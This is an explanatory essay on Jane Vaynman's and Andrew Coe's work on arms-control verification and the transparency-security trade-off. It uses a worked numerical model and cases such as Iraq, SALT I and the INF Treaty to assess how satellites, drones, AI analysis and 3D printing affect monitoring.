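# Vaynman's "Better Monitoring and Better Spying": emerging technology, arms control and the verification of AI agreements

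## The trade-off between transparency and security

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* is an article by the political scientist Jane Vaynman about how new technology affects arms control, meaning agreements in which rival states limit their weapons or forces. It won the 2020 Janne Nolan Prize for early-career scholars (Kissinger Center, Johns Hopkins University, *The Janne Nolan Prize*). The *Texas National Security Review* published it in Fall 2021 in a special issue in Nolan's memory (Vaynman and Hodges 2021, notes to the podcast episode *How Technology Changes Arms Control*).

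Vaynman argues that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier to achieve. The information a state needs to check an agreement can give it a military advantage over the state it is checking, so a better monitoring tool may also be a better spying tool. She examines how small satellites, drones, AI and digital additive manufacturing (such as 3D printing) each affect what a state can see from outside, how well inspectors can prove what information they do and do not collect, and how easily a state can hide weapons.

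Suppose two rivals, A and B, agree that B will keep no long-range missiles at a certain air base. *Monitoring* is whatever A does to find out what is at the base. *Verification* is A's judgment, based on what it finds, about whether B is keeping the agreement. If the missiles are huge and stand in the open, A can count them from a satellite or pay someone in the nearby town to count them. This is *unilateral monitoring*, which needs no help from B, and an agreement that relies on it alone is a *closed deal*. If the missiles fit inside an ordinary hangar, A needs access to the base. This requires *cooperative monitoring*, which B permits or assists, and an agreement that relies on it is an *open deal*.

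A's inspectors walk through the hangars to check for missiles and find none. They also see how thick the doors are, where B keeps the fuel, and that a third of the fighters have no engines. This *collateral information* is irrelevant to the agreement, but all of it would help someone planning to bomb the base.

### Why fear of cheating is not enough

The article's theory comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), which Vaynman wrote with a fellow political scientist, Andrew Coe. Arming is expensive. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why rivals seldom negotiate the outcome that arming would produce and keep the money, as they could in principle. In a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between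 states.

The usual explanation for why states rarely agree to limit arms is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation must be incomplete, because arming, unlike resolve, is not inherently hard to observe. A state that wants to prove it is not arming can let the other side inspect it. With enough access, the other side would spot cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other. A fuller explanation has to account for why states refuse to let inspectors in.

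### The model

Coe and Vaynman answer with a game between a monitoring state A and an arming state B. The two are dividing a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period. Both discount the future by a factor δ, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1−δ). Each period runs like this:

1. A offers a split of the issues, or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these alike, as "war" or "an arms race".
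2. B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public immediately.
4. If B has invested without success, A finds out with probability $\tau_c$ when B is closed and $\tau_o$ when B is open, where $\tau_o$ is at least as high. A can miss cheating but never gets a false alarm.

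The value of conflict to each side, $W^A$ or $W^B$, depends on B's condition, marked by the subscript c when B is closed, o when B is open and n when B is newly armed. Arms help B in a conflict and hurt A. Openness, if it has any effect, helps A and hurts B, so $W_o^A \ge W_c^A$ and $W_o^B \le W_c^B$. Most of the paper's results depend on this assumption. Coe and Vaynman argue that openness would not help B by displaying its strength, because B would already have revealed anything it gains from revealing.

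Without a deal, B stays closed and invests, and A either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman note in their online appendix that B stays closed only to avoid fighting at a disadvantage, not to conceal its arming, which A already expects.

A closed deal is possible if unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat (Corollary 1), which is the position that satellites had created by the time of SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms. If it is not good enough, the two sides need an open deal. Proposition 3 gives two conditions for one, and both must hold. The condition that keeps B from cheating behind the inspectors' backs is

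$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

The right side is B's temptation to arm, which is the gain from being armed instead of punished, times the chance that B succeeds in arming, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what B puts at risk. S is the surplus, the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides from arming or conflict: $S = 1/(1-\delta) - V_p^A - V_p^B$, where $V_p^A$ and $V_p^B$ are what A and B get once the deal has broken down and A is punishing B. B forfeits the surplus if its investment succeeds and so becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it. A punishes B by going back to having no deal or, when A would do better that way, by attacking B while B is still open. The lowest $\tau_o$ that deters B is the *transparency requirement*.

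The condition that keeps both sides from breaking the deal openly is

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

Here A's alternative is to attack next period, while B is exposed, for a value of $W_o^A$. B's alternative is to expel the inspectors and arm, which costs k now and yields $W_n^B$ if it works and the no-deal value $V_c^B$ if it does not. The deal has to give each side at least as much as its alternative, and the two sides have only 1/(1−δ) to divide. The 1 at the front is the current period's value, which they have already divided by the time B can cheat. The more the inspectors learn, the larger $W_o^A$ becomes and the harder it is to give both sides enough. The highest $\tau_o$ at which the deal can still do so is the *security requirement*.

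Suppose inspectors learn only whether B is complying. Conflict is then worth the same to each side whether B is open or closed, so the security requirement is always met, and B can raise $\tau_o$ until the transparency requirement is met too. A deal is therefore always possible, however great B's temptation, even if detection is uncertain (Corollary 2). A deal with perfect detection leaves A at least as able to respond to B's arming as it would be without a deal, and it saves both sides money. This argument depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that λ and k are small and B cannot get far before A reacts.

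If inspections leak information, the level of access must be above the transparency requirement and below the security requirement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the *transparency–security trade-off*. If the transparency requirement is higher than the security requirement, no level of access works, so there is no deal (Corollary 3). A would learn so much from any inspection thorough enough to reassure it that it would rather use the knowledge than keep the agreement, and it cannot commit not to. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and get much the same result, except that a severe trade-off for either state is enough to rule out a deal.

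### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Coe and Vaynman's. λ is large here to keep the figures round, but the paper assumes it is small.

Let δ = 0.9, so the whole stream of issues is worth 10. Let λ = 0.5 and k = 0.2. While B is closed and unarmed, conflict is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, so fighting destroys 2. Once B is armed, conflict is worth 7 to B. Without a deal, A fights at once. Unilateral monitoring catches an unsuccessful investment half the time, which is too weak for a closed deal because B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.5 × (7 − 3) − 0.2 = 1.6, while it risks only 0.9 × 0.75 × 2 = 1.35.

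Inspection raises the chance of detection from 0.5 to τ. It also shifts s(τ − 0.5) of conflict value from B to A, where a higher s means that inspections reveal more information A could use against B in a conflict.

| Leakage s | Least detection that deters B | Most detection B can safely allow | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.78 | no limit | a deal at any τ from 0.78 up |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | a deal only between 0.87 and 0.94 |
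| 1 | even 1 is too little | 0.72 | no deal |

In the middle row, perfect detection makes a deal impossible. At τ = 1 the two sides' alternatives to a deal add up to 10.025, slightly more than the 10 available, whereas at τ = 0.9 they add up to 9.98. A negotiator who insisted on perfect inspection would lose an agreement that was possible with somewhat looser inspection.

Leakage also raises the minimum level of detection needed to deter B from 0.78 to 0.87, because A now has a better fallback and will concede less to B under the deal, while the payoff from successful cheating is still 7. The range between the two requirements shrinks to zero at s ≈ 0.57.

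Corollary 2 depends heavily on short periods. If s returns to 0 and λ rises to 0.9, with the other numbers unchanged, B almost always finishes its weapon before A can react. B's temptation, 3.04, then exceeds the risk, 1.8, even with certain detection, so the deal fails although nothing leaks.

### What makes the trade-off severe

How much sensitive information inspections reveal depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow, takes place at a few large plants, and is hard to disguise. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, could happen at any of many military bases, and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would have to see far more of what B wants to keep secret to be as confident about weapons work as about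 production.

The security risk of inspections also depends on who is inspected. Inspectors will learn little that is new if civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs, but almost any visit is a risk if the army owns the sites and the government hides its economic troubles and the quarrels among its officers. Coe and Vaynman apply this reasoning to the Iran nuclear deal, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics called that a gap, but the bases were also potential targets, and Iran might well have refused a deal that covered them.

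### Iraq, 1990–2003

The trade-off looks most severe in Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, had to account for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Both governments would have done better under a deal in which Iraq disarmed and proved it, and the United States dropped the sanctions and left the regime alone.

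A closed deal was not possible. American intelligence had missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family dispute. Iraq had also kept the people it would need to rebuild these programmes. In the model's terms, λ was high and $\tau_c$ was low.

That left inspection, and the inspectors had to go where Saddam was most vulnerable. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved presidential palaces or the Special Security Organization. Saddam lived in the palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work. The Special Security Organization both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, as the defector told the CIA, according to Time. On captured tapes, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors'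 latest request would endanger the regime.

They had reason to worry, because the United States was covertly trying to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. According to CBS News, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and a leading UNSCOM inspector, wrote that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. He did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

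UNSCOM had cameras inside Iraqi installations, and in 1996 American technicians added equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a March 1999 *Washington Post* report, citing US officials, that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept Iraqi commanders' microwave transmissions. The Clinton administration had confirmed a separate operation against the coded radio of Iraq's security services. If the *Post* report was right, the same equipment was used for both monitoring and spying, so Iraq could not have accepted the monitoring without the spying.

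Senior officials in Washington took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt. American analysts came to assume that the regime was being deceptive because it had weapons to hide, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010). The intelligence community's conclusion in 2002 that the programmes were still running rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at concealment, so analysts gave little weight to the lack of evidence. A few analysts suggested that the regime might be protecting itself. The model supports their view, since a state in B's position refuses inspection whether or not it has anything illegal to hide.

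Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that if inspections had not put the regime at risk, Saddam would have let the inspectors look wherever they liked, and the war would not have happened. That seems too strong for the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding weapons. The Foreign Service Journal describes a favourite Iraqi tactic of delaying inspectors for an hour or two while staff "cleansed" a site. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes after sanctions ended. The explanation fits the later 1990s much better, when there was little left to find but the quarrel over the palaces continued. Enough inspection was certainly feasible, because the Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and settled the question at modest cost, though by then there was no regime for inspections to endanger.

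Iraq is one of three settings in the study, along with the great powers' arms talks between the world wars and the superpowers' negotiations during the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all global arming over the past two centuries. That figure measures military spending in rivalries where a severe trade-off arose at least some of the time, not the share of failed negotiations that the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety, which is a reasonable way to test how widely a theory applies but a poor way to estimate how often it does.

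### Domestic politics as a rival explanation

Some scholars accept that fear of espionage hindered agreements but think domestic politics was the bigger obstacle. The best known is Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. As Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, she argues that a government can use instruments to learn how likely it is to catch a violation, but how likely is enough is a political decision. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. Opponents of a ban could always describe another way to cheat, such as setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity to muffle the shock, and insist that the mere possibility was disqualifying. The treaty signed that year did not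 cover underground tests. Allan Krass similarly warns at the start of his book on verification, written at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that disagreements about verification "often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all".

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is a problem only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspection revealed nothing a rival could exploit, each government could offer the other side's hawks as much inspection as they wanted, leaving them no grounds to object. Coe and Vaynman also argue that even people who want military superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost.

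This works against a hawk who sincerely fears cheating, but less well against one who dislikes the agreement itself and will raise the standard of proof whenever it is met. Coe and Vaynman's evidence also suggests that domestic politics affects how severe the trade-off looks, so the perceived risk can fall even if the secrets themselves don't change. In the talks that led to the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet leadership accepted inspections partly because it had concluded that its generals were protecting bureaucratic waste and incompetence more than military secrets.

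In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman also gives domestic politics a large role, though a different one from Gallagher's. She argues that upheaval inside the *other* state, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes agreements more likely. A state that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure, and may think a deal with heavy monitoring is worth the risk. A state that was sure of its partner's good behaviour also becomes less sure, and asks for a written agreement with light reporting. The model cannot represent either change, because A knows from the start exactly how tempted B is. In the book, exposing military secrets is still a drawback of monitoring, but that exposure can stay the same while a change of government shifts what each side believes about the other. That would help to explain why two rivals can refuse a deal for years and then sign one.

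## Three ways a technology changes the trade-off

Vaynman assesses a technology by how it affects unilateral monitoring, demonstrable control over information, and concealment. Each factor corresponds to a number in the worked example, where A wants assurance that B is not secretly arming.

Unilateral monitoring improves when a state can see more of its rival without help. In the example, A detects half of unsuccessful attempts to arm, but a closed deal needs a detection rate of about 0.78. New satellites that raise the rate to 0.8 make a closed deal possible. B then does not have to admit inspectors, so it no longer matters how much information they would leak.

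*Demonstrable control over information* is the inspecting side's ability to show the inspected state what it collects, and that it collects nothing more. An inspector who ignores the fuel store and the missing engines, but cannot prove it, leaves B as worried as before. Better control lowers the leakage, s. If s falls from 1 to 0.5, an open deal becomes possible. A tool that makes inspectors better spies raises s again and makes the deal impossible.

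Better concealment makes both kinds of deal harder to reach. Suppose s is 0.5, and B learns to hide its work so well that unilateral detection falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Inspectors then have to discover much more themselves, which exposes more of B. Deterring B requires detection of about 0.97, but B can safely allow only about 0.64.

| Change | Unilateral detection | Leakage s | Least detection that deters B | Most detection B can safely allow | Result |
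| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | even 1 is too little | 0.72 | no deal |
| Better unilateral monitoring | 0.8 | 1 | 0.78 | no inspection needed | closed deal |
| Better control over information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | open deal |
| Better control, but also better concealment | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.64 | no deal |

Better unilateral monitoring can also help an open deal, because it leaves inspectors less to find. With unilateral detection at 0.2, an open deal survives leakage up to about 0.32. At 0.5, the limit is about 0.57. Detection of 0.7 is still too low for a closed deal, but it raises the open deal's limit to about 1.18. This depends on the example's assumption that leakage grows with how much inspectors add to what A already knows. If every visit leaked the same amount, satellites would help less.

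### From the Freeze to SALT I

Coe and Vaynman's online appendix compares two negotiations that provide the clearest historical case for unilateral monitoring. In 1964 the United States proposed a "Freeze" that would hold both superpowers' long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels, with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials were not keen on them either, because they worried that inspecting re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead through the atmosphere, would reveal how American warheads worked and were meant to get past defences. But they also thought they could not check Soviet compliance without such access, so there was no deal.

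In SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States dropped its demand for inspections because it trusted its satellites to verify compliance. The satellites could reliably count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

Besides satellites, the balance of forces had changed. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, which was reason enough to refuse it. The comparison therefore can't show that satellites alone made the difference. The switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers is better evidence, because a change in the balance of forces would not explain why the negotiators chose to limit what satellites could see.

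Monitoring by satellite also required some help from the monitored states. Gleason (2020) quotes the standard treaty language, which goes back in substance to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each side promises not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", chiefly its satellites, and not to use concealment that impedes verification. Concealment is therefore partly negotiable. "Closed" deals are also less closed than the name suggests, because Coe and Vaynman themselves count acting in the open as a form of cooperation.

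### The INF sensor

Satellites were not good enough to monitor the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated. These missiles were smaller than the ones in silos and sat on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related facilities. According to Coe and Vaynman, American policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

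In the second round, the United States asked for intrusive access to only one production plant. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The sensor almost purely improved control over information. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the monitoring was good enough and much safer for both sides.

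It is hard to say how much the sensor contributed, since Soviet leaders were also changing their minds in those years about whether their generals had much worth hiding. The new procedures explain the American change of position better than the Soviet one, because the Americans had been objecting to specific risks that narrower access removed.

### Small satellites

Small satellites look the most favourable of the four technologies on Vaynman's factors. They are cheap enough to launch in large numbers, so one passes over any given site often. Some carry synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from reflected microwaves and works at night and through cloud. This narrows the gap in coverage that made INF missiles so hard to monitor.

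Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describe how much these satellites can detect. Digging one American Minuteman-type silo produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, which is hard to hide. Over two months in 2021, several teams of non-government analysts reported hundreds of new silos in northern China.

Satellites also do fairly well on control over information. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites Vaynman for the point that small satellites are often more transparent than drones. One likely reason is that the observed state can work out when a satellite will pass and roughly what its camera can resolve. Morić and Korda emphasise that commercial images have a further advantage because a government can show them to its treaty partner or the public without revealing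 what its own spy satellites can do.

The obvious worry is that satellites will help a state target its rival's forces. Townsend (2021), in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, warns that satellites will soon observe military forces in near real time, anywhere and in any conditions, and that whichever nation uses this best will have an overwhelming advantage. Such satellites would certainly improve spying on B, but they would do so even if B refused a deal. The agreement therefore doesn't cause this exposure, whereas it does cause the exposure from an inspector's visit.

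A technology can still break a closed deal by changing B's incentive to arm. Suppose the satellites that raise the chance of detection to 0.8 also help A find B's airfields, which moves 0.1 of conflict value from B to A while B is unarmed. B's temptation to arm rises from 1.6 to 1.645, but it risks only 1.62 by arming, so the deal fails. If the satellites hurt B just as much after it armed, the temptation would stay at 1.6 and the deal would hold. The danger is greatest when the weapons B might build are harder to find than the ones it already has.

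### Drones

A drone can fly lower than a satellite, stay over a site for longer and view it from the side. But for unilateral monitoring, it has to enter or come close to the other state's airspace, where it may not survive. If it is shot down, others can also learn its owner's secrets. Montgomery mentions the US Navy Global Hawk that Iran shot down and rebuilt.

That leaves drones mainly as tools for open deals, where the host may struggle to control what information they collect. A drone sent to photograph one hangar also passes over everything on the way to it, and the host may not be able to tell what other equipment it carries. The host could supply the drone, fix its route and check the recordings before handing them over, but the inspecting side would then have to worry about tampering.

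States have had this dispute before over piloted aircraft. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers open their skies to each other's planes, and the Soviet Union refused, saying the flights would be used for spying, as Coe and Vaynman recount. A later Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights, but by 2018 Russia and the United States had been accusing each other for some time of misusing it for spying, according to Meier (2018), in *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty*. Drones would make such flights cheaper but wouldn't settle the dispute. They seem likely to help only where the two sides can agree on a narrow task and the host can check that the drone did nothing else.

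### AI as an analytic tool

The other monitoring tools mostly collect information, whereas AI makes it easier to process, so it can improve unilateral monitoring without new sensors. Morić and Korda show an algorithm detecting and classifying aeroplanes and helicopters in radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. Similar software could monitor many bases continuously and flag changes for human analysts to check.

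Montgomery notes that one attempt to use machine learning to find proliferation-related activity in news articles missed known risks. That attempt dates from early 2021, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. He also cites Vaynman for a more lasting concern, that AI is fragile and opaque, which may lower confidence in what it finds. A government that accuses a rival of cheating has to explain why it thinks so, and it will not persuade many people by saying only that a model flagged the activity.

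The formal model excludes false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that a modest rate would not change their results much. A high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because B might be punished even when it complied. An AI system that detects more cheating but also raises more false alarms could therefore leave the two sides worse off.

AI makes it harder for an inspected state to control what information it reveals. Even if the state limits a camera's resolution, it can't control what a future system will infer from the pictures. Daley argues that better analysis improves both detection and collateral inference, and that a state has to consider what its rival may later learn from stored data. Records that look harmless today may be revealing once someone combines them with satellite images and purchasing data.

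Whether AI helps arms control on balance depends on how much it improves unilateral monitoring. A modest improvement in analysis can be worse than either no improvement or a large one. If AI raises unilateral detection from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raises the leakage from inspections from 0.5 to 0.8, deterring B takes detection of about 0.90, while B can safely allow only about 0.88, so a deal that was possible before no longer is. If AI instead raises unilateral detection to 0.8, a closed deal becomes possible and the leakage from inspections is irrelevant.

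AI can help with hiding as well. Montgomery points out that states could use deepfakes and disinformation as cover for a weapons programme.

### Digital additive manufacturing

Additive manufacturing builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. Unlike the other three technologies, it is a way of making things rather than watching them, and it mainly affects concealment. Montgomery explains that it produces less waste for outsiders to detect, may make facilities easier to hide and could help a state get around sanctions. In the example, this lowers unilateral detection, which leads to more intrusive inspection.

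Montgomery thinks people exaggerate the danger. The missing waste matters mostly for making a bomb's core, and outsiders are most likely to discover a secret programme at other stages. Printed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat probably revealed North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson. Printing centrifuge parts also takes special powders, such as maraging steel, and orders for them can serve as a warning. Using the printers takes a good deal of practical skill that does not come with the digital file.

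Speed also matters, though Vaynman's three factors do not directly include it. Printing might let a state arm faster, which the model represents as a higher λ. A high λ can rule out a deal even when detection is certain and nothing leaks. In the example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough. The example's λ is artificially large, but a technology that shortens the time between cheating and success could hurt arms control even if it hid nothing.

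### Satellites in place of inspectors

In November 2025, Morić and Korda proposed a plan that would test how far improved satellites can replace inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, was about to expire. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and would not accept regular on-site inspections. Morić and Korda would keep the treaty's limits, restart the exchange of data and replace inspectors with what they call *cooperative technical means*, in which each side actively helps the other monitor it by satellite.

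The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and set a time window for the host to open the silo's door while a satellite passed overhead. The host would also open submarine hatches in port. It could cover parts of the interior that the treaty did not concern. Mobile launchers and bombers could carry codes that satellites can read, and the host could uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles so that the other side could count them. That count would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads, because a satellite can't tell a real warhead from a decoy.

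Unilateral monitoring already works well for some of this. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US State Department's arms-control bureau had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But satellites alone can't show how many warheads each missile carries. Morić and Korda warn that both countries could load hundreds more onto missiles they already have, possibly doubling their deployed warheads within a few years. That is why they need an open deal, though one without inspectors.

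Their plan gives the host a great deal of control over information, because the host decides what to uncover. It is weaker on detection, because the inspecting side sees inside a launcher only at a time the host knows about. The study is a little inconsistent about how much this matters. It suggests that the measures could provide the same transparency as New START's regime, but also says that they would at first be less likely to detect cheating than on-site inspections. The second claim is more convincing, given the problem with decoys. But weaker monitoring can be enough if it leaks less information. In the example, when s is cut from 0.5 to 0.25, the detection needed to deter B falls from 0.87 to 0.82.

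Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that the last binding transparency framework for US and Russian strategic forces ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vaynman's factors explain only part of that outcome. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation, he complained that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. Satellite monitoring can address the complaint about access, but not the wider hostility between the two countries.

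### Whether the effects cancel out

Montgomery doubts that any of these technologies will have much net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. New technology is hard to absorb, and other states react to it with export controls, sabotage and better monitoring. Those trying to hide adapt too, because they learn from every published satellite discovery what is easy to find.

Montgomery's main evidence is the network of A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to finish its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves needed two on average. Khan's customers all used the same parts, which American and British intelligence could track, and this led to the interception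 of a ship carrying centrifuge parts in 2003. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation. North Korea fits this argument less well because it chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, though its first bomb test, in 2006, used plutonium and did not depend on the centrifuges.

This is one case, and Montgomery is asking about the number of nuclear-armed states, not whether two rivals can agree on limits. Effects that cancel out over decades can still leave long periods in which no deal is possible. The effects also don't all act on the same thing. Better satellites may make up for better hiding, but they don't give an inspected state more control over the information a drone or an algorithm gathers. The Khan case does support Vaynman on unilateral monitoring. Montgomery writes that the warning signs from the network made deals possible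 because they came while Iran's programme was still small and Libya's barely existed.

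## Dual use and why limits on AI are hard to inspect

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they learn very little from an image of a vaccine plant's roof. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe try to explain why some technologies are much harder to limit than others. Volpe works at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so the label "dual-use" explains little by itself. Vaynman and Volpe think two properties matter more.

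*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the two forms look like, whether they share a production process, how states deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat without hiding the technology, so the other side needs more monitoring to catch it.

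*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitoring reveals more when integration is high, because other weapons use the same technology or are located near it. Suppose two states ban armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making any. They also learn about the country's capacity to build other military drones, which buildings to bomb in a war, and perhaps how a commercial firm designs its power systems.

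In the earlier worked example, low distinguishability lowers the share of cheating that A detects without help, and high integration raises the leakage, s.

### Testing the idea on weapons

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and scored each as high or low on both properties. Five changed enough over time to count twice, for a total of 29 episodes.

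| Type of technology | Prediction | Episodes | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguishable, few uses | Best prospects | 2 | Agreements in both: long-range rockets from 1970, space weapons before 1970 |
| Indistinguishable, few uses | Possible with intrusive inspection or a narrow ban | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
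| Distinguishable, many uses | Possible with outside monitoring or restricted inspection | 16 | Limits of some kind in all 16, though in three of them victors imposed the limits on defeated states |
| Indistinguishable, many uses | "Dead zone", where no agreement works | 5 | None on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space since 1970; one on biotechnology, with serious verification problems |

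In the group of 16, states relied on outside monitoring alone in eight cases and on restricted inspections in seven. Air defence and submarines appear in both counts because states treated the strategic and non-strategic versions differently.

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons needed inspectors. An American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities but usually couldn't tell what went on inside without inspection. States accepted inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials did worry that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

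The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show the opposite case. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The first round stalled even though the two governments signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles, in June 1979. That is good evidence for the theory, because their hostility can't easily explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other didn't.

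Vaynman and Volpe also offer a new explanation for why the 1964 Freeze failed and SALT I succeeded, which is that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile programme. By 1971 the two looked quite different, because missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger. Satellites had also improved, which certainly helped.

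The dataset supports the idea of a dead zone better than it supports the rest of the ranking. "Modest" prospects turned out about as well as the "best" ones, at least when the technology was distinguishable. But the dead zone contains only five episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe already knew which technologies had produced agreements when they scored them.

### Battleships and bombers between the wars

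In the arms talks of the 1920s and 1930s, the same great powers discussed several kinds of weapon at about the same time. They agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but reached no agreement on air or land forces.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference largely to monitoring. A battleship was enormous and took years to build, usually in an open shipyard where spies and reporters could see it. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Small violations of the tonnage limits could escape notice, but they didn't matter much.

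Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made commercial planes could switch quickly to military ones. British officials wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and the Americans ruled out direct limits on military aircraft for the same reason. Armies posed a similar problem because a country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers.

Inspection could have helped. The Allies had inspected Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany couldn't refuse because it had lost the war. Britain and France both thought the inspections had worked, though they were laborious. According to the appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's article, many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to keep coming back without warning.

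Britain could refuse inspections, and it did so because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". This shortage was the secret ministers most wanted to protect, partly from France. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth.

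This history supports the claim that distinguishability matters, but it fits badly with the dataset. Vaynman and Volpe score fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable from 1903 to 2020, because combat planes have no real civilian equivalent. They give warships the same scores as aircraft on both properties, so the theory predicts the same result for each. Their entry on aircraft lists later agreements, such as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but not the interwar failure.

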